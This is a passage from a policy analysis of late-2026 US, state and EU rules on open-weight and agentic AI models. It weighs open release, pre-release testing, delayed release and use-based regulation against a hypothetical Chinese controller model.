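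It never mentions open weights, and it mentions agents only in a clause on crime, which directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers.

The framework that followed in August exempted open models, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported after the White House met with technology companies. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, but Axios reports that it explicitly avoids restricting open models after release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that open models could be reviewed later if they make a breakthrough in capability.

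This is a strange way to divide the models if the aim is safety, because it exempts the ones that nobody can withdraw after a bad test result. The exemption makes more sense as a way to protect competition.

### The ban that the White House considered

Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on July 16, and within days officials were discussing how to restrict Chinese models. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with the developers, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

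The administration separated its complaint about China from its view of open models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that officials defended open development while accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through large-scale distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table".

Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and many other companies then signed a July 24 letter against restrictions. Google and OpenAI joined them over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not. Nearly 200 start-ups sent their own letter, according to CEPA, a policy institute. One founder predicted that a ban would immediately put hundreds of companies out of business.

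Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a ban, arguing in a statement published by Anthropic that criminals would ignore it because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A ban would also do nothing about existing copies, as Notebookcheck points out about Kimi K3.

The White House backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October it had neither blacklisted Chinese open-model developers over distillation nor issued a comprehensive policy on the subject. Zhou describes a narrower response that includes bans on government purchases. The argument has since moved to Congress. On December 2, Dille (2026) covered an appeal by the Business Software Alliance in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

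A ban aimed at particular developers would still have made Kimi K3 harder to rent from a US host, and few people can run a model of that size themselves. But it would mainly have hurt honest customers, and an attacker could have used a foreign host.

### State laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report when they deploy a new model, and they must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

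California's law does not exempt open-weight models, and it counts letting others copy or modify a model as deployment. However, if Kimi K3 took about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, its training compute was less than a quarter of the law's threshold.

SB 53 covers catastrophic risks that include a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control, but it does not regulate agents as a category. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has similar aims and is due to take effect in January 2027. Neither law requires developers to get the state's permission before releasing a model.

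The federal government has shown it is willing to fight state AI laws in court. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. That law doesn't target frontier developers, but the case suggests that laws like California's could face a challenge too.

| Rule | Binding on developers? | Open weights | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
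| EU AI Act | Yes | Fewer duties if truly open source, unless the model poses systemic risk | General rules apply; autonomy can count towards systemic risk |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | Not mentioned | Only in the clause on crime |
| August 2026 federal framework | No | Exempt | Text not public |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations | Same duties as closed models | No separate category, but covers some harm by autonomous models |

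None of these rules limits what a controller may let its subagents do, so the operator of an ordinary booking agent still has to set those limits.

### Release openly by default

The July letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), gives the fullest case for open release. It argues that a few closed models would become single points of failure and leave critical technology in the hands of a few companies. It also argues that open release benefits customers and outside researchers, and that defenders need models comparable to those of their attackers.

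Concentration of power is the best of these arguments, because the alternatives don't address it. Lambert also expects open models to be the only way for most countries to gain their own foothold in AI. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accuses the leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition", as quoted in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026).

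The signatories have interests of their own. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, as The Decoder notes, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Sacks's suspicion of Anthropic's motives applies to them as well, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong.

The letter concedes the main difficulty: a developer loses control of the weights after release, and modified versions are hard to trace. Its comparison with open-source software doesn't account for this. Users of an open-source program want the fix when someone finds a flaw, but an attacker will keep the old version of a model that helps with an attack.

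Amodei also disputes the claim that wide access necessarily favours defenders. In biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. The letter's argument is more convincing for software, where companies can ship a fix within weeks. A policy of open release by default therefore needs an exception for at least some biological capabilities, and someone has to test models for those capabilities.

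Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, makes a different case for openness. Most capable open models are Chinese, so Hedlin wants the US to make developing safer ones a national priority. This could help honest users, who often take whichever good model is available, but an attacker could still choose the least safe one.

### Test before release, and hold back dangerous models

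Amodei wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the system could become law once the tests had proved reliable.

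This approach is appealing because it replaces a general argument about openness with evidence about a particular model. If the tests found nothing dangerous, the developer could publish the weights. The tests would have to include versions of the model with the refusals removed, because some users will remove them.

Critics worry about who would control the tests. Sacks has said that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Fortune (2026) replies that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Regulatory capture is still a risk, because the companies with the most staff to spare would have the most influence over the tests. Exempting weaker models helps small developers only until they build a strong model.

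A legal challenge is also likely in the US. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) writes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

Foreign release is a harder problem. Amodei accepts that testing would work only if it were global and even the Chinese Communist Party agreed to it. He thinks this might be possible for biological weapons because China would benefit too. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests making access to the US market depend on passing the tests. This would give Moonshot, which earns money from American customers, a reason to cooperate. It would have less effect on a developer that gives its model away and doesn't need those customers.

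Testing could also lead regulators to treat equally capable models differently. They might allow a closed model because its developer monitors users, but hold back an open one. The difference arises because only the closed model's developer can correct a mistake, though open developers would call it unfair. Anthropic mentions research on training methods that might make open models safer, which could eventually reduce the conflict.

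### Delay release until defenders have prepared

A third approach is to delay when a capability becomes public, on the assumption that it eventually will. Z.ai did this on a small scale when it delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks. Executive Order 14409 includes some of the measures for a larger effort: early access for trusted partners, a clearinghouse to coordinate fixes for software flaws, and help for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities in getting defensive tools.

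But the order sets no minimum time for partners to use a model before everyone else gets it. The 30 days are the maximum for the government's own access. A partner would need enough lead time to find a flaw, plus about 59 days to fix it and give users time to install the fix.

A delay also ends for everyone as soon as one developer publishes a similar model. A delay that lasts until defenders are "ready" may never end, because some organisations never install updates. A fixed period with a public end date avoids that problem. It would suit software flaws better than biological risks, for which no realistic delay would give defenders enough time.

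### Regulate use instead of models

Governments could also leave model releases unregulated and regulate how people use the models. The July letter's call for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" points toward this approach, and the EU's high-risk rules follow the same principle. The deploying company is usually the one that knows what an agent can spend, delete or send. Regulating use also avoids deciding which models are open enough or large enough to deserve different treatment.

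Rules on use do nothing to keep a dangerous capability from criminals. Prosecutors can act only after an attack, and only if they can find the attacker, who may be in another country. Waiting for harm before acting is acceptable for a mistaken booking, and perhaps for many cyberattacks, but with a pandemic it would be too late. Everyday agents need rules on use, but those rules can't be the only protection against the worst cases.

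### One new model under all four approaches

Suppose a Chinese company finishes a trillion-parameter controller on January 1. It matches the best closed controller released on September 1, both at directing subagents and at breaking into small company networks. The restaurant chain wants to use it for bookings, but it would also appeal to criminals who want to attack the chain.

Under the rules of December 2026, the company could publish the weights that day. The US framework covers neither foreign nor open models, and the model would probably be below California's threshold. The EU would probably presume that the model poses systemic risk and require testing, but the company would not need permission to release it.

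**An open release** gives the chain a cheaper controller that it can rent from several hosts, and it gives the criminals the same model. Defenders have had the closed model for 122 days, if it was available to them from the start. If fixing a flaw and installing the fix takes 59 days, they are protected only against flaws they had found and reported by November 3.

**A delay.** Holding the weights back gives defenders more time, and the amount they need depends on the lag:

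| Lag | Added delay | Days to find and report flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | None | 63 |
| 4 months | 30 days | 93 |
| None | 30 days | None (29 days too short) |
| None | 90 days | 31 |

Even a short delay is useful when open models lag by four months, but if they did not lag, a 30-day delay would end before most users had installed any fixes. A government that relies on delays would therefore have to lengthen them as open models catch up, just when developers would have more to lose by waiting.

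Suppose evaluators test an open model before release by removing its refusals, and find that it can attack small networks. Whether withholding it is worthwhile depends on what is already public. If an existing open model succeeds in one attempt out of ten and this one succeeds in six, releasing it would add a serious danger. If another open model already succeeds in five out of ten, withholding this one would achieve little. The developer might also refuse the test, in which case the US could restrict the developer's business with American hosts but not downloads of the model.

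**Rules on use** don't change on release day. The chain must still limit its agent's payments and keep logs, as it would with a closed controller, and its bank still checks large transfers, no matter who requests them. These rules would reduce the damage from mistakes and some thefts, but they wouldn't stop someone from using the model to break into the chain's network.

A combination of measures would protect the chain best, starting with those that don't need the developer's cooperation. Rules for deployers and services would work from the first day, whatever the Chinese company did. A mandatory test with a short, fixed delay would add protection when developers comply. When they don't, governments can still test the weights as soon as they are public. Finishing those tests within a few days, instead of the three weeks CAISI needed for GLM-5.2, would give companies like the chain an earlier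 warning.
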